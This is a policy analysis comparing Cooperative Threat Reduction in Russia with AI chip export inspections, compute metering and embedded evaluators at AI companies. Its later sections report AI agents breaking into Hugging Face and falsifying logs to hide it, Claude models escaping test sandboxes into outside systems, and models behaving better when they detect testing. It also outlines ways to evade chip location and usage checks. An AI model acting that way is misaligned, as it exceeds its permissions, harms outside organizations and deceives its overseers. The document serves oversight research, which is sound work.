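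### Russia declines to renew the umbrella agreement

The umbrella agreement, last extended in 2006, was due to expire in June 2013. In mid-2012 the United States proposed another extension on mostly the same terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. In October Russia said it would not sign. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, quoted by RIA Novosti (2012), said the American proposals did not match Moscow's ideas about cooperation in this area.

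Russian officials gave three main reasons:

- **Money.** Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said that Russia's "financial capabilities are now substantially bigger", as von Twickel (2012) reported in The Moscow Times.
- **Status.** Officials disliked being treated as recipients of aid. A Foreign Ministry source quoted by TASS, a Russian news agency, called the agreement discriminatory and said that it ignored how Russia had changed since the 1990s.
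- **Secrecy.** TASS also cited concerns that the United States was learning too much about Russia's weapons. American officials told the newspaper Kommersant that the Russians had stressed guarding state secrets, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia Walks Out of Nunn-Lugar Agreement*.

Some Americans thought Russia wanted better terms rather than an end to the program. Senator Lugar had met Russian foreign and defense ministry officials that August. In a statement quoted in the Ploughshares Fund's *Russia Ready to Let Nunn-Lugar Lapse*, he said they had asked to amend the agreement and had never said they intended to end it. His spokesman told Bellona that Russia had rejected only the current agreement, and that earlier negotiations had followed the same pattern. Luongo, who had helped write *Renewing the Partnership*, suggested Russia might object to the liability terms.

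The Congressional Research Service put more weight on access, reporting that Russian officials seemed unwilling to let American contractors into sensitive military facilities even if it meant losing the aid money.

Events supported both interpretations. Lugar was right that Russia would accept some cooperation on new terms. On June 14, 2013, three days before the umbrella agreement expired, the two governments signed a narrower protocol to a 2003 agreement that European countries had used to fund nuclear cleanup in Russia. The protocol let the Energy Department continue helping to secure nuclear material and also covered customs controls, radioactive sources and the dismantling of nuclear submarines.

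But the Russian Defense Ministry did not take part, so joint work on eliminating missiles and bombers and on securing warheads ended. The chemical weapons projects also ended, although the two governments kept discussing technical cooperation. The ministry's concern for secrecy, along with the fact that much of the work was finished, is a more likely reason for its departure than liability alone, since the new protocol still protected the United States from liability. The State Department said that Russia would take full responsibility for the warhead and missile work. American inspectors could still check Russia's deployed long-range weapons under New START, the arms control treaty of 2010.

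### The end of the material protection work

In 2013 the Russian government said it considered the joint work at its own nuclear material sites essentially complete, according to Lab-to-Lab. The U.S. Energy Department still planned to continue it. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine, and the United States imposed sanctions. That November, Russia told the United States it would not approve any new nuclear security projects for 2015, and in December it formally ended nearly all remaining cooperation.

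In its 2020 review, GAO describes the decision as a response to the sanctions. Budjeryn and colleagues also mention the conflict over Ukraine, but add that Russian security had improved considerably and that the relationship between donor and recipient needed to become a partnership of equals. The conflict best explains why the work stopped so abruptly, but it does not explain the Defense Ministry's withdrawal in 2013 or Russia's claim that year that the work on nuclear material was nearly done.

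Opposition had grown in Congress too. In 2014 the House passed a defense bill that would have blocked the aid until Russian forces left Ukraine and Russia complied with two arms control treaties. The final version dropped these conditions. But every year from fiscal year 2015 through GAO's 2020 review, Congress largely barred the Energy Department's nuclear security agency from funding new work in Russia. The energy secretary could waive the ban, but none had done so. From fiscal year 2017, a waiver also required an urgent nuclear threat in Russia and the agreement of the secretaries of defense and state.

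The Americans left some projects unfinished. At one site, several kilometers of fencing, guard towers and sensors were only partly installed. At another, the Energy Department had set aside $1 million to move the guards closer to the material and $300,000 for new alarm software, but Russia ended the cooperation before signing the contracts. One team estimated that it had completed 90 percent of the projects at its site. Others had completed less, and the records were too incomplete for GAO to calculate how much of the work was finished across all 25 sites in the program.

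### What outsiders knew in 2020

GAO could not establish whether the American systems were still working. The latest direct observations came mostly from 2014 or earlier, and few Americans had visited the sites since. Russia declined GAO's requests to interview its officials and site managers. GAO also asked the Central Intelligence Agency for information on the risks but received none. GAO's report is the public version of a classified one, so the US government may have known more than it disclosed.

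The last American assessments, mostly from 2012 to 2014, were moderately encouraging. The department's teams rated each site on seven aspects of its ability to maintain its own security, such as training, equipment repair and testing. Since the ratings GAO reported in 2010, the number of high scores had risen by about half and the number of low scores had fallen by about half. But many sites still scored low in some areas. In their final reports, the teams raised concerns about funding, how quickly guards responded and how well sites tested their systems. Some cameras and other equipment from the early years were already outdated.

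The people the program had trained also remained. Lab-to-Lab puts their number at about 10,000, taught by both American and Russian experts. Their training may last longer than the cameras, but they still need managers who will pay for repairs.

Outsiders could learn more about national rules than about individual sites. The Energy Department kept working with Rostekhnadzor, the Russian regulator for civilian nuclear sites, and provided technical support on 11 regulations. American officials did not regard such exchanges as aid, because the two sides shared the costs and both benefited. However, the Americans mostly did not know whether the sites were following the rules. Some people GAO interviewed believed, based on conversations with Russian officials, that Russia was paying enough for security. Others doubted that it had replaced the American money.

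The outside experts GAO interviewed thought Russian sites had probably kept up their defenses against intruders but were not doing enough to prevent theft by employees. One said the security services had tightened their control of the closed cities, which may have reduced this risk for the time being. But the expert warned that sites relying on guards might neglect accounting for nuclear material, which had also been a weakness of the Soviet system.

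Most people GAO interviewed saw benefits in working with Russia again, mainly through training and exchange visits by experts, but they were pessimistic about the chances of this happening. Russia would expect equal treatment, although many of its sites could not afford to send staff abroad. Russia also wanted any talks on nuclear security to include nuclear energy, safety and science, a condition the United States had refused. GAO did not hear from Russian officials, so it could not tell whether lifting the American funding ban would make any difference.

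## Supplying AI chips in return for inspection of data centers

By 2012 Russia could pay for fences and alarms at its own weapons facilities, so American aid gave Washington little leverage to get access to them. Few governments can replace American AI chips as easily as Russia could replace that aid. Since 2024 the United States has attached conditions to some chip exports. At first these included a right to inspect the data centers that received the chips.

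An AI data center is a building or campus with thousands of specialized chips and the electricity, cooling and fast network connections they need. Developers use the chips to train models and to run them for customers. Training uses an enormous amount of arithmetic to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 800 years to do that many, but 10,000 such chips could finish in a month. The chips would have to exchange results constantly, so developers usually keep them close together.

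According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this dependence on chips makes large training runs easier to regulate than data or algorithms. The runs need buildings and power that outsiders can detect, and a government can withhold the chips or count the operations they perform. The United States is best placed to withhold the chips. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) reported in October that no rival yet matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and that chips from AMD and Qualcomm needed the same American approvals.

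### The 2024 inspection terms

In October 2023 the United States began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, according to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*. Officials worried that Chinese companies would get the chips through these countries. A year later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, let data centers apply for advance approval to receive chips without a separate license for each shipment (Federal Register, 2024). Data centers in China and other countries under American arms embargoes could not apply.

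An applicant had to describe its security, its current and potential customers, any ties to blacklisted companies, and how much computing power each use required. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments would evaluate the application and consider whether the host government had given assurances about safe and secure use.

The operator had to agree to on-site reviews by US government representatives to check that it was meeting the conditions of its approval. Those conditions could include keeping out people who worked for blacklisted companies and limiting the computing power it provided to countries of concern. Twice a year the operator would report its chip inventory, when the chips had arrived, and how it and each customer were using them. American officials could examine the supporting records on site. BIS could suspend or revoke the approval.

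These terms were firmer than the American audit right in Russia, which allowed audits at the sites only "if possible". The section on reviews set no notice period and no yearly limit on visits. But if a chip stopped needing a license for the country where it was installed, its conditions lapsed, although BIS could still review the older records. A change of policy in Washington could therefore end the conditions while the chips kept running.

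BIS planned to list each approved data center by name and location. In January 2025, a much broader rule split the program in two, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). In May 2025, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the broader rule. It formally rescinded the rule and removed the data center program in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

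### The Gulf agreements

The Trump administration instead made separate deals with Gulf governments. The United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed on a framework for AI cooperation in May 2025. In November the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42, an AI company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, and to Humain, its Saudi rival. Each could receive the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors.

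The department said that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". People familiar with the deals would not give the specific conditions, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. It is therefore unclear whether American officials may enter either company's data centers.

In February 2026 G42 announced a plan to let American officials monitor its chips. Jacob Helberg, an undersecretary of state, told a House committee that the company would voluntarily use cryptographic tracking and verify its end users. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reported that he said this could give American policymakers "total transparency" about improper access to G42's chips in the UAE. At that point, G42 had announced only that it intended to develop the system.

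In July 2026 BIS let UAE government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), the rule that made this change, mentions that BIS has an export control officer in the country who works with local authorities to monitor trade. The rule doesn't give American officials the right to inspect data centers, though the 2025 agreements might. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless they become American companies or BIS renews it.

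The November 2026 rule relies mainly on suppliers and data center operators to do the checking. A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The supplier must also get information about how the data center checks its customers. If the data center refuses to provide it, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

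| Arrangement | Who may enter | What the checks cover | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 program for approved data centers | US government representatives | Chip inventory, security, customers and use | Rescinded |
| 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain | Not disclosed | Security and reporting; details not disclosed | G42 also covered by the July 2026 rule |
| G42's plan of February 2026 | No visits announced | Remote tracking of chips and users | Announced as voluntary |
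| July 2026 rule for the UAE | No right of entry in the rule | Trade in sensitive goods; records of some exports | In force; G42 and Core42 approval expires in April 2027 |
| November 2026 rule on remote computing | Relies on suppliers' checks | Customers' ownership and the computing they use | In force |

Neither the July rule nor the press coverage of the Gulf approvals mentions an inspection that has taken place. American officials may have visited without announcing it, but outsiders cannot yet judge how well the Gulf arrangements work.

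### Counting and locating the chips

An inspector could compare the serial numbers of installed chips with the shipping records and look for empty racks. This would show how many of the chips were in the building that day. The operator could move some of them the following week, so the supplier would need repeated visits or a signal from the chips.

One possible signal of a chip's location is the time a message takes to reach it and return. A trusted computer near the data center sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so if the reply arrives after four milliseconds, the chip is at most about 400 kilometers away by cable. That could show that a chip registered in Abu Dhabi was not in Shanghai, but not which building it was in. Someone who extracted the key could also use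 it in another device near the trusted computer and move the real chip elsewhere.

Inspectors rely mostly on documents, such as contracts, to establish who owns the chips. But the owner often rents the chips to others, and a renter may be acting for someone else. Under the November rule, suppliers should therefore consider who owns or controls a data center's customers, and whether a customer is training a model for a restricted company.

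### Measuring how much computing they do

Data centers that rent out chips already record how long each customer uses them, for billing. Ansari rates such records as usable now, although they cover only one provider at a time and omit companies that run their own chips. Software can also recognize training from patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. In one set of tests it was 95 percent accurate across ten kinds of model, but the tests assumed a cooperative operator. Nobody has systematically measured how the software performs when someone disguises the work.

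Electricity meter readings are harder to dispute but give less detail. Ansari reports that training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. The campus planned for the UAE would have a capacity of 5 gigawatts, more than 30,000 times as much. A meter for the whole campus could show that it was busy, but a training run the size of BLOOM's would be too small to notice in the total. Climate simulations can also draw power in much the same way as AI training, and no published study has measured how often a power-based check would mistake one for the other.

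A meter inside the chip would be more precise. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations and data transfers, but they were made for debugging, and the owner could tamper with them through the chip's control software. One proposal would spread 10,000 small security circuits across each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, adding less than 1 percent to the H100's 80 billion. Each circuit would have an allowance that ran down as the chip worked, and the chip would need a new license to continue. Another proposal would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip to monitor everything going in and out. This processor could perhaps report only the total amount of computing, much as the information barrier designed for Mayak was to show only whether a container passed.

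These meters do not yet exist in working form. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, then another four years before enough chips had them. If work had begun when the paper appeared in April 2026, that point would come in late 2031 at the earliest. Chips delivered before then would lack the meters unless someone replaced or modified them. Ansari suggests designing the equipment to reveal tampering, as international nuclear inspectors' seals do, because preventing a government from tampering with a chip is probably unrealistic.

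Even a perfect meter would not identify the model. Ten thousand chips running for a month might be used to train one large model or hundreds of small ones, or to run a model trained elsewhere that answers customers' questions. Of two training runs of the same size, one could produce a system for predicting the weather and the other a system for breaking into computers. An inspector would need to see the code, training data or weights to learn which model the operator had trained, and would need to test the model to judge its safety.

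The amount of computing used in training is still a useful warning. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting training when it reaches a computing limit, because regulators can measure computing before a dangerous model exists. One of the paper's contributors works with PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt. But the paper acknowledges that better algorithms steadily reduce the computing needed for a given ability, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit.

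### A delivery in five batches

Suppose a supplier agrees to deliver 100,000 chips in five batches of 20,000. Three months after each batch, inspectors check the serial numbers of all the chips delivered so far, the customer list and the usage records. The supplier releases the next batch only if the buyer passes. These numbers are invented.

Shipping the chips in batches limits the supplier's losses. If the buyer secretly sends its first 20,000 chips to another country, the inspectors should notice before the other 80,000 leave the factory. The inspectors need the serial numbers because the buyer could otherwise show them the same chips at every visit.

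But each time a batch arrives, the buyer has less to lose by refusing a check, because it would lose only the batches still to come. Suppose every chip the buyer already has would be worth a quarter more without checks, because the buyer could then rent it to anyone. The last three columns measure value in inspected chips, after the buyer has paid for them. In the last column, another supplier offers replacements worth 60 percent as much to the buyer, so refusing loses the buyer only 40 percent of the value of the later batches.

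| Batches delivered | Chips in hand | Chips still to come | Gain from refusing checks | Loss with no other supplier | Loss with another supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 5,000 | 80,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 | 24,000 |
| 3 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 15,000 | 40,000 | 16,000 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0 | 25,000 | 0 | 0 |

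If the buyer has no other supplier, it has good reason to accept the first three checks and does equally well by accepting or refusing the fourth. If it has another supplier, it has only slight reason to accept the third and does better by refusing the fourth. In either case, the supplier has no chips left to withhold after the last delivery.

In Russia, the Defense Department could withhold payment until an American had accepted the work, and a missile could not be used again once it was cut up. But a chip that passes inspection can go to a different customer the next day, so the supplier needs leverage for as long as the chips are useful.

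Future sales provide some leverage. AI companies want each new generation of chips, so a buyer that refuses inspection may fall behind even if it keeps the chips it has. For example, the April 2027 deadline for G42 and Core42 puts their future deliveries at risk without taking back chips they already have. Under the November rule, operators already serving restricted companies must get a license within 90 days or face future export restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

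Chips that stopped working without a renewed license would give the supplier more leverage over the buyer. They would also let a foreign government switch off the buyer's data center, perhaps during an unrelated dispute. A buyer that expected this might pay more for chips from another supplier.

### Whose interests the conditions serve

American officials have mostly used chip conditions to keep computing power from China and to strengthen alliances. The 2024 rule mentioned that advanced models could make it easier to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons. But the reports it required covered chips, customers and use, and it did not require operators to test their models for these dangers.

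The decision to ease export controls for the UAE in July 2026 had even less to do with safety. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cited the country's status as a major defense partner and its support for American interests, including Operation Epic Fury. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, noted that the change would also create revenue for American technology companies. Commerce Department staff had advised against easing the controls because it might help China get American technology, according to Mail.ru's *Politico*, a Russian summary of the American news outlet's report.

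The clause about becoming an American company is the clearest sign of strategic control. *Will G42 become a US company?* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) reports that export control experts said they had never seen such language and did not understand how it fit into national security policy. The rule does not specify whether G42 would have to move its headquarters, sell a majority stake or only register in an American state. None of these changes would reveal how G42's chips were being used.

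A count of chips is useful for safety even if officials ordered the count to stop smuggling. The motive matters more when the supplier has to decide whether to enforce the terms, because a government that wants an ally's investment or help in a war may overlook a missed inspection. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that the uncertainty over G42's status would last as long as Washington saw a commercial interest and no evidence of risk.

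### Chinese chips and rented computing

A buyer that dislikes the terms could try to buy chips from China instead. G42 once worked with Huawei, which makes its own AI chips, and later promised to divest from it. Humain has promised not to buy Huawei equipment. Such promises help American companies, and they also keep out a rival supplier, which preserves the leverage behind any inspections.

Silicon reported in 2024 that American restrictions had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Microsoft and Nvidia similarly argued that the stricter rules of the Biden years would push allies toward China. Both companies stood to lose sales, but the example above shows why their argument matters even if the Chinese chips are worse. A buyer could also install Chinese chips in a separate hall, where an inspection right limited to American chips might not apply, just as the audit right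 in Russia did not cover Russian missile fuel.

American policy toward China has also become less strict. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial for certain chip sales there with case-by-case review. The rule caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive, and it relies on the Chinese recipient to keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips remotely.

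Renting computing power is another way around the controls. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips while Chinese companies apparently could rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not itself subject to export controls, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The November rule requires a license once a data center, or a group of linked ones, provides restricted companies with more computing power than about 750 H100 chips.

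A Chinese company might stay below that limit by renting 700 chips at each of 20 unconnected data centers, 14,000 in all. If it linked the sites for a single training run, they would probably count as one data center under the rule. Without those links, the chips would be poorly suited to training a large model but could still run finished models or many small experiments. Inspectors visiting any one site would find nothing unusual.

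### The supplier's own companies

American companies need no export license for chips they install in the United States, so export conditions do not apply to their data centers there. Abroad, they often get easier terms than local companies. The July rule lets Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI receive chips in the UAE without a license, and their approval, unlike G42's, has no expiry date. The November rule requires licenses for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil but exempts recipients headquartered in the United States if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

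This difference makes some sense if the purpose is to keep chips from China, because American courts and regulators have direct authority over American companies. But it leaves a large gap for AI safety, since a dangerous model could just as well come from a data center in Texas as from one in Abu Dhabi. A 2023 executive order required American developers to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari finds that rules in the United States, the European Union and Britain have all relied on companies' own figures for training, without an independent technical check.

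Importing countries may come to resent the inspections, as Russian officials did when the Americans wanted to see more of Mayak than they would show of Hanford. The UAE could ask to inspect American data centers in return, but it has no chips to withhold if the United States refuses. The Netherlands is in a stronger position because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But ASML sells to chipmakers, so conditions on its machines would not by themselves get Dutch inspectors into American data centers.

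## Offering security and safety help for access to AI developers

Export conditions on chips do not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic in the United States, so a foreign government that wanted to see how they train and guard their models would have to offer them something else. Americans got into Arzamas-16 partly by paying for cameras, alarms and scientists' work. Leading AI developers can buy such equipment themselves. But in 2026 some of their systems broke into other organizations' computers, and the companies began letting in outside specialists to investigate and to check their safeguards.

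### Who gets in now

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is the closest thing to a foreign overseer of American AI companies. It tests their models, often before release, under voluntary arrangements with the companies. Its staff can question a model and give it tasks remotely, without holding a copy of the weights. In return, the companies get testers who can draw on a friendly government's knowledge of cyberattacks and weapons.

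Some private groups have seen more. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran on OpenAI's models, were taking part in a safety exercise, and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, investigated the break-in with another group, Redwood Research, and published its findings in August.

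METR then began looking into Anthropic, whose Claude models had escaped from supposedly sealed test environments and entered the systems of outside organizations. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR approaches such cases by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training that might have encouraged the behavior.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with continuing access to its models and staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would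 help attackers or competitors. The evaluators would see this confidential material and publish their conclusions.

OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on November 16. Three appear below with Anthropic's evaluators, and the fourth is Transluce, another small safety research group.

| Evaluator | Company | Work | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assessing risks | Access like an employee's; METR publishes the results |
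| Accenture, a consulting company | Anthropic | Observing how Anthropic builds and uses models | Anthropic pays |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error | METR sets its priorities within that run |
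| Goodfire | OpenAI | Studying the insides of models | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives each group the access it thinks the assessment needs, whereas an employee can follow a suspicion from one project to the next. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. This protects readers better than undisclosed removals would, but they still cannot judge the missing evidence.

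None of these evaluators works for a rival government. Being foreign does not by itself disqualify an evaluator, since Apollo began in London, as did Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work at Anthropic.

### The case for trading help for access

The Russian experience suggests an argument that help could also open AI developers to a foreign government. It depends on six premises:

1. The host sees a danger that it cannot handle alone.
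2. The helper has something the host lacks.
3. The helper has to enter to deliver it.
4. The host can keep its secrets from the helper.
5. The host's government consents.
6. The host continues to need the help.

If any of these six conditions is false, access never begins or does not last. Russia's antiplague institutes would have benefited from better security, but their ministry kept Americans out. Missile sites that had worked with Americans for years left the program once Russia could cover the costs itself. Whether the conditions hold also depends on who is seeking access. METR may satisfy all six at a company where a Chinese ministry would satisfy two or three.

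### Admitting a danger

The director of Arzamas-16 took more than two years to concede to Siegfried Hecker that plutonium security was a problem. AI companies have been quicker to admit theirs. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins, and OpenAI let outsiders study its agents' attack. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of systems vastly smarter than themselves, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

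An AI developer that admits a danger may still be able to handle it alone. OpenAI has its own safety researchers and far more computing power than any evaluator. It could have investigated the Hugging Face attack without METR, but outsiders would have had less reason to believe the result. METR's staff may also notice things that insiders miss, which is part of what OpenAI has asked them to do in its largest training run.

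A rival government faces a further difficulty, because the company's own government may consider the rival part of the danger. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called American technological leadership the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An American company worried about Chinese spies would be very unlikely to ask the Chinese government to guard its computers. In the 1990s, by contrast, Washington and Moscow both feared that a third party would steal Russian uranium, and the United States had no need to steal it.

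### What a rich company might still want

Two contracts worth $100,000 each gained Los Alamos a good deal of trust at Arzamas-16, where staff were not getting regular salaries. By contrast, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Congress had authorized $6.4 billion, in the dollars of the time, for all the threat reduction programs in the former Soviet Union by early 2003. A foreign government is therefore unlikely to buy its way into a leading developer, but it might offer other things:

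| Offer | Could the company get it elsewhere? | Would the helper have to enter? |
|---|---|---|
| Money or equipment | Yes | No, or only briefly |
| Protection against theft of weights | Yes, from its own staff, security firms and government | Yes |
| Data on incidents abroad | Often not | No |
| Testing methods | Mostly | Sometimes |
| A finding that outsiders believe | Not from its own staff | Yes |
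| Access to a rival's developers | No | Yes, on both sides |

Protecting model weights from theft looks most like the earlier work to protect nuclear material. A helper would map the computers that hold the weights, find out who can copy them, and try to break in. A company has to trust anyone who does this at least as much as it trusts its own security staff. An allied government might qualify if it could warn the company about a particular group of hackers, but the company could often get the same warning through its own government.

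Incident data is easier for a rival to offer. VOA reports that, according to Australia, an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there. After such a breach, the victim's computers hold evidence the developer may lack, such as what the agent tried first and what it took. A Chinese hospital or bank could hold similar evidence about an American model. But the Chinese government could send the records without visiting the developer, so this offer would not give it access to the developer's facilities.

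A company's money also does little to make an evaluation credible, because readers may discount the findings of an evaluator it pays. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds, but the nonprofits would still need to get those funds from somewhere. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised this problem in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC story.

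A foreign government would pay its own inspectors, so they would not depend on the company for income. They might have other reasons to be unfair to the company, such as helping a competitor at home. A clean report from Chinese inspectors on an American developer would therefore be unusually convincing in Beijing.

Access to a country's own AI developers is the strongest offer on the list, because only a rival can make it. It is also the offer least like Cooperative Threat Reduction, in which access went mostly one way. Two governments trading visits to their AI companies would be closer to START, and they would need to agree on what counted as an equal visit. The question of equal visits to Mayak and Hanford limited American access for years.

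### Does the help require entry?

Until recently, outside testers often received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late and too little:

- A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the model could do harm there, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor.
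- Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm.
- A model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

The Hugging Face attack supports the first reason. Apollo points out that the attack arose much earlier in development than the final version, so tests on that version could not have caught it. Apollo sells evaluations, so it gains from this conclusion, but readers do not have to rely on Apollo for the timing of the attack.

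Evaluators therefore need saved copies of the model from different stages of training, records of what it did, and conversations with the people who trained it. OpenAI has agreed to give METR the copies and records for one training run. For Apollo's assessment, it will also provide researchers who can explain them. Evaluators can get much of this access through a computer account, whereas Americans in Russia's closed cities had to be there in person to check whether a vault door shut. Evaluators may still learn more by sitting near the engineers.

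Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to confirm or disprove. At OpenAI, Apollo will assess four:

- Training did not reward the model for working against its developers.
- Demanding tests do not provoke such behavior.
- The model has not tried it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

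A tester with only the finished model could work on the second claim but could say little about the first or third.

Apollo's terms also include something like the written certificates that Russian site directors gave instead of letting Americans in. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Apollo's staff will have more evidence than an American project manager who had only a director's certificate from Sarov, because they will have heard the employee and can look for other evidence.

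Some safety help requires less contact. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who has studied how nuclear powers shared safety technology with rivals, argues that the amount depends on how complex the technology is. A government can describe a simple safeguard on paper, but complicated systems require specialists to work together at length, which makes it harder for either side to hide what it does not want to share. If he is right, a rival could send a developer a list of test questions at little risk, but checking how a company monitors thousands of agents would expose much more.

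### What a visitor could carry away

The strongest objection to admitting a rival's experts is that they could steal what they came to inspect. Stealing enough uranium for a bomb meant carrying about 25 kilograms past guards and radiation monitors, and an accurate inventory would have shown the loss. Copying an AI model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

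The copying could also be fast. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each would be a one-terabyte file. It would fit on a pocket-sized drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second could send it in a little over two hours. If the company limited outgoing data from those machines to 10 gigabytes a day, the theft would take 100 days, and security staff would have more time to notice it. A patient thief could still stay below the limit, as the worker at the Luch plant stayed within the losses that its accountants allowed.

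Model weights are easier to protect than training methods, because a company can restrict access to a file, but a visitor can remember a method that may take only an hour to explain. Evaluators need enough expertise to understand what they see, and that same expertise would make them effective spies. Russian security officers worried about American engineers for the same reason.

The rival also has more to gain from access than the United States had in Russia. Russian secrets might have exposed weaknesses in particular warheads, but American laboratories already knew how to build hydrogen bombs, and Washington had more plutonium than it wanted. A Chinese developer, however, could use an American training method at once. Washington would be showing its closest competitor what keeps the United States ahead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel covered by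 VOA that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying compliance with the treaty against biological weapons because it might expose companies' proprietary information.

One reply to the objection is to control the test so tightly that the visitors never handle the model. It could work like this:

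1. The developer computes a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The visitors bring their questions on a machine that both sides have examined.
3. The developer loads the model in a room with no outside connection, and the machine checks the fingerprint.
4. The model answers the questions.
5. The machine reports only whether the score passed an agreed limit, then erases the questions and answers.

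This resembles the information barrier that American laboratories designed for the plutonium store at Mayak, and it should keep the weights safe if the machine works properly. But the fingerprint shows only that two files match. The visitors would still have to inspect the company's servers to confirm that its agents ran on the same model. The model might also recognize that it is being tested. Specialists have no agreed set of measurements for showing that a model is safe, whereas the two sides at Mayak could define weapons plutonium by its isotopes and mass. METR's assessment at OpenAI depends on investigating anything that looks odd, and a machine that shows only a pass or a fail would prevent that.

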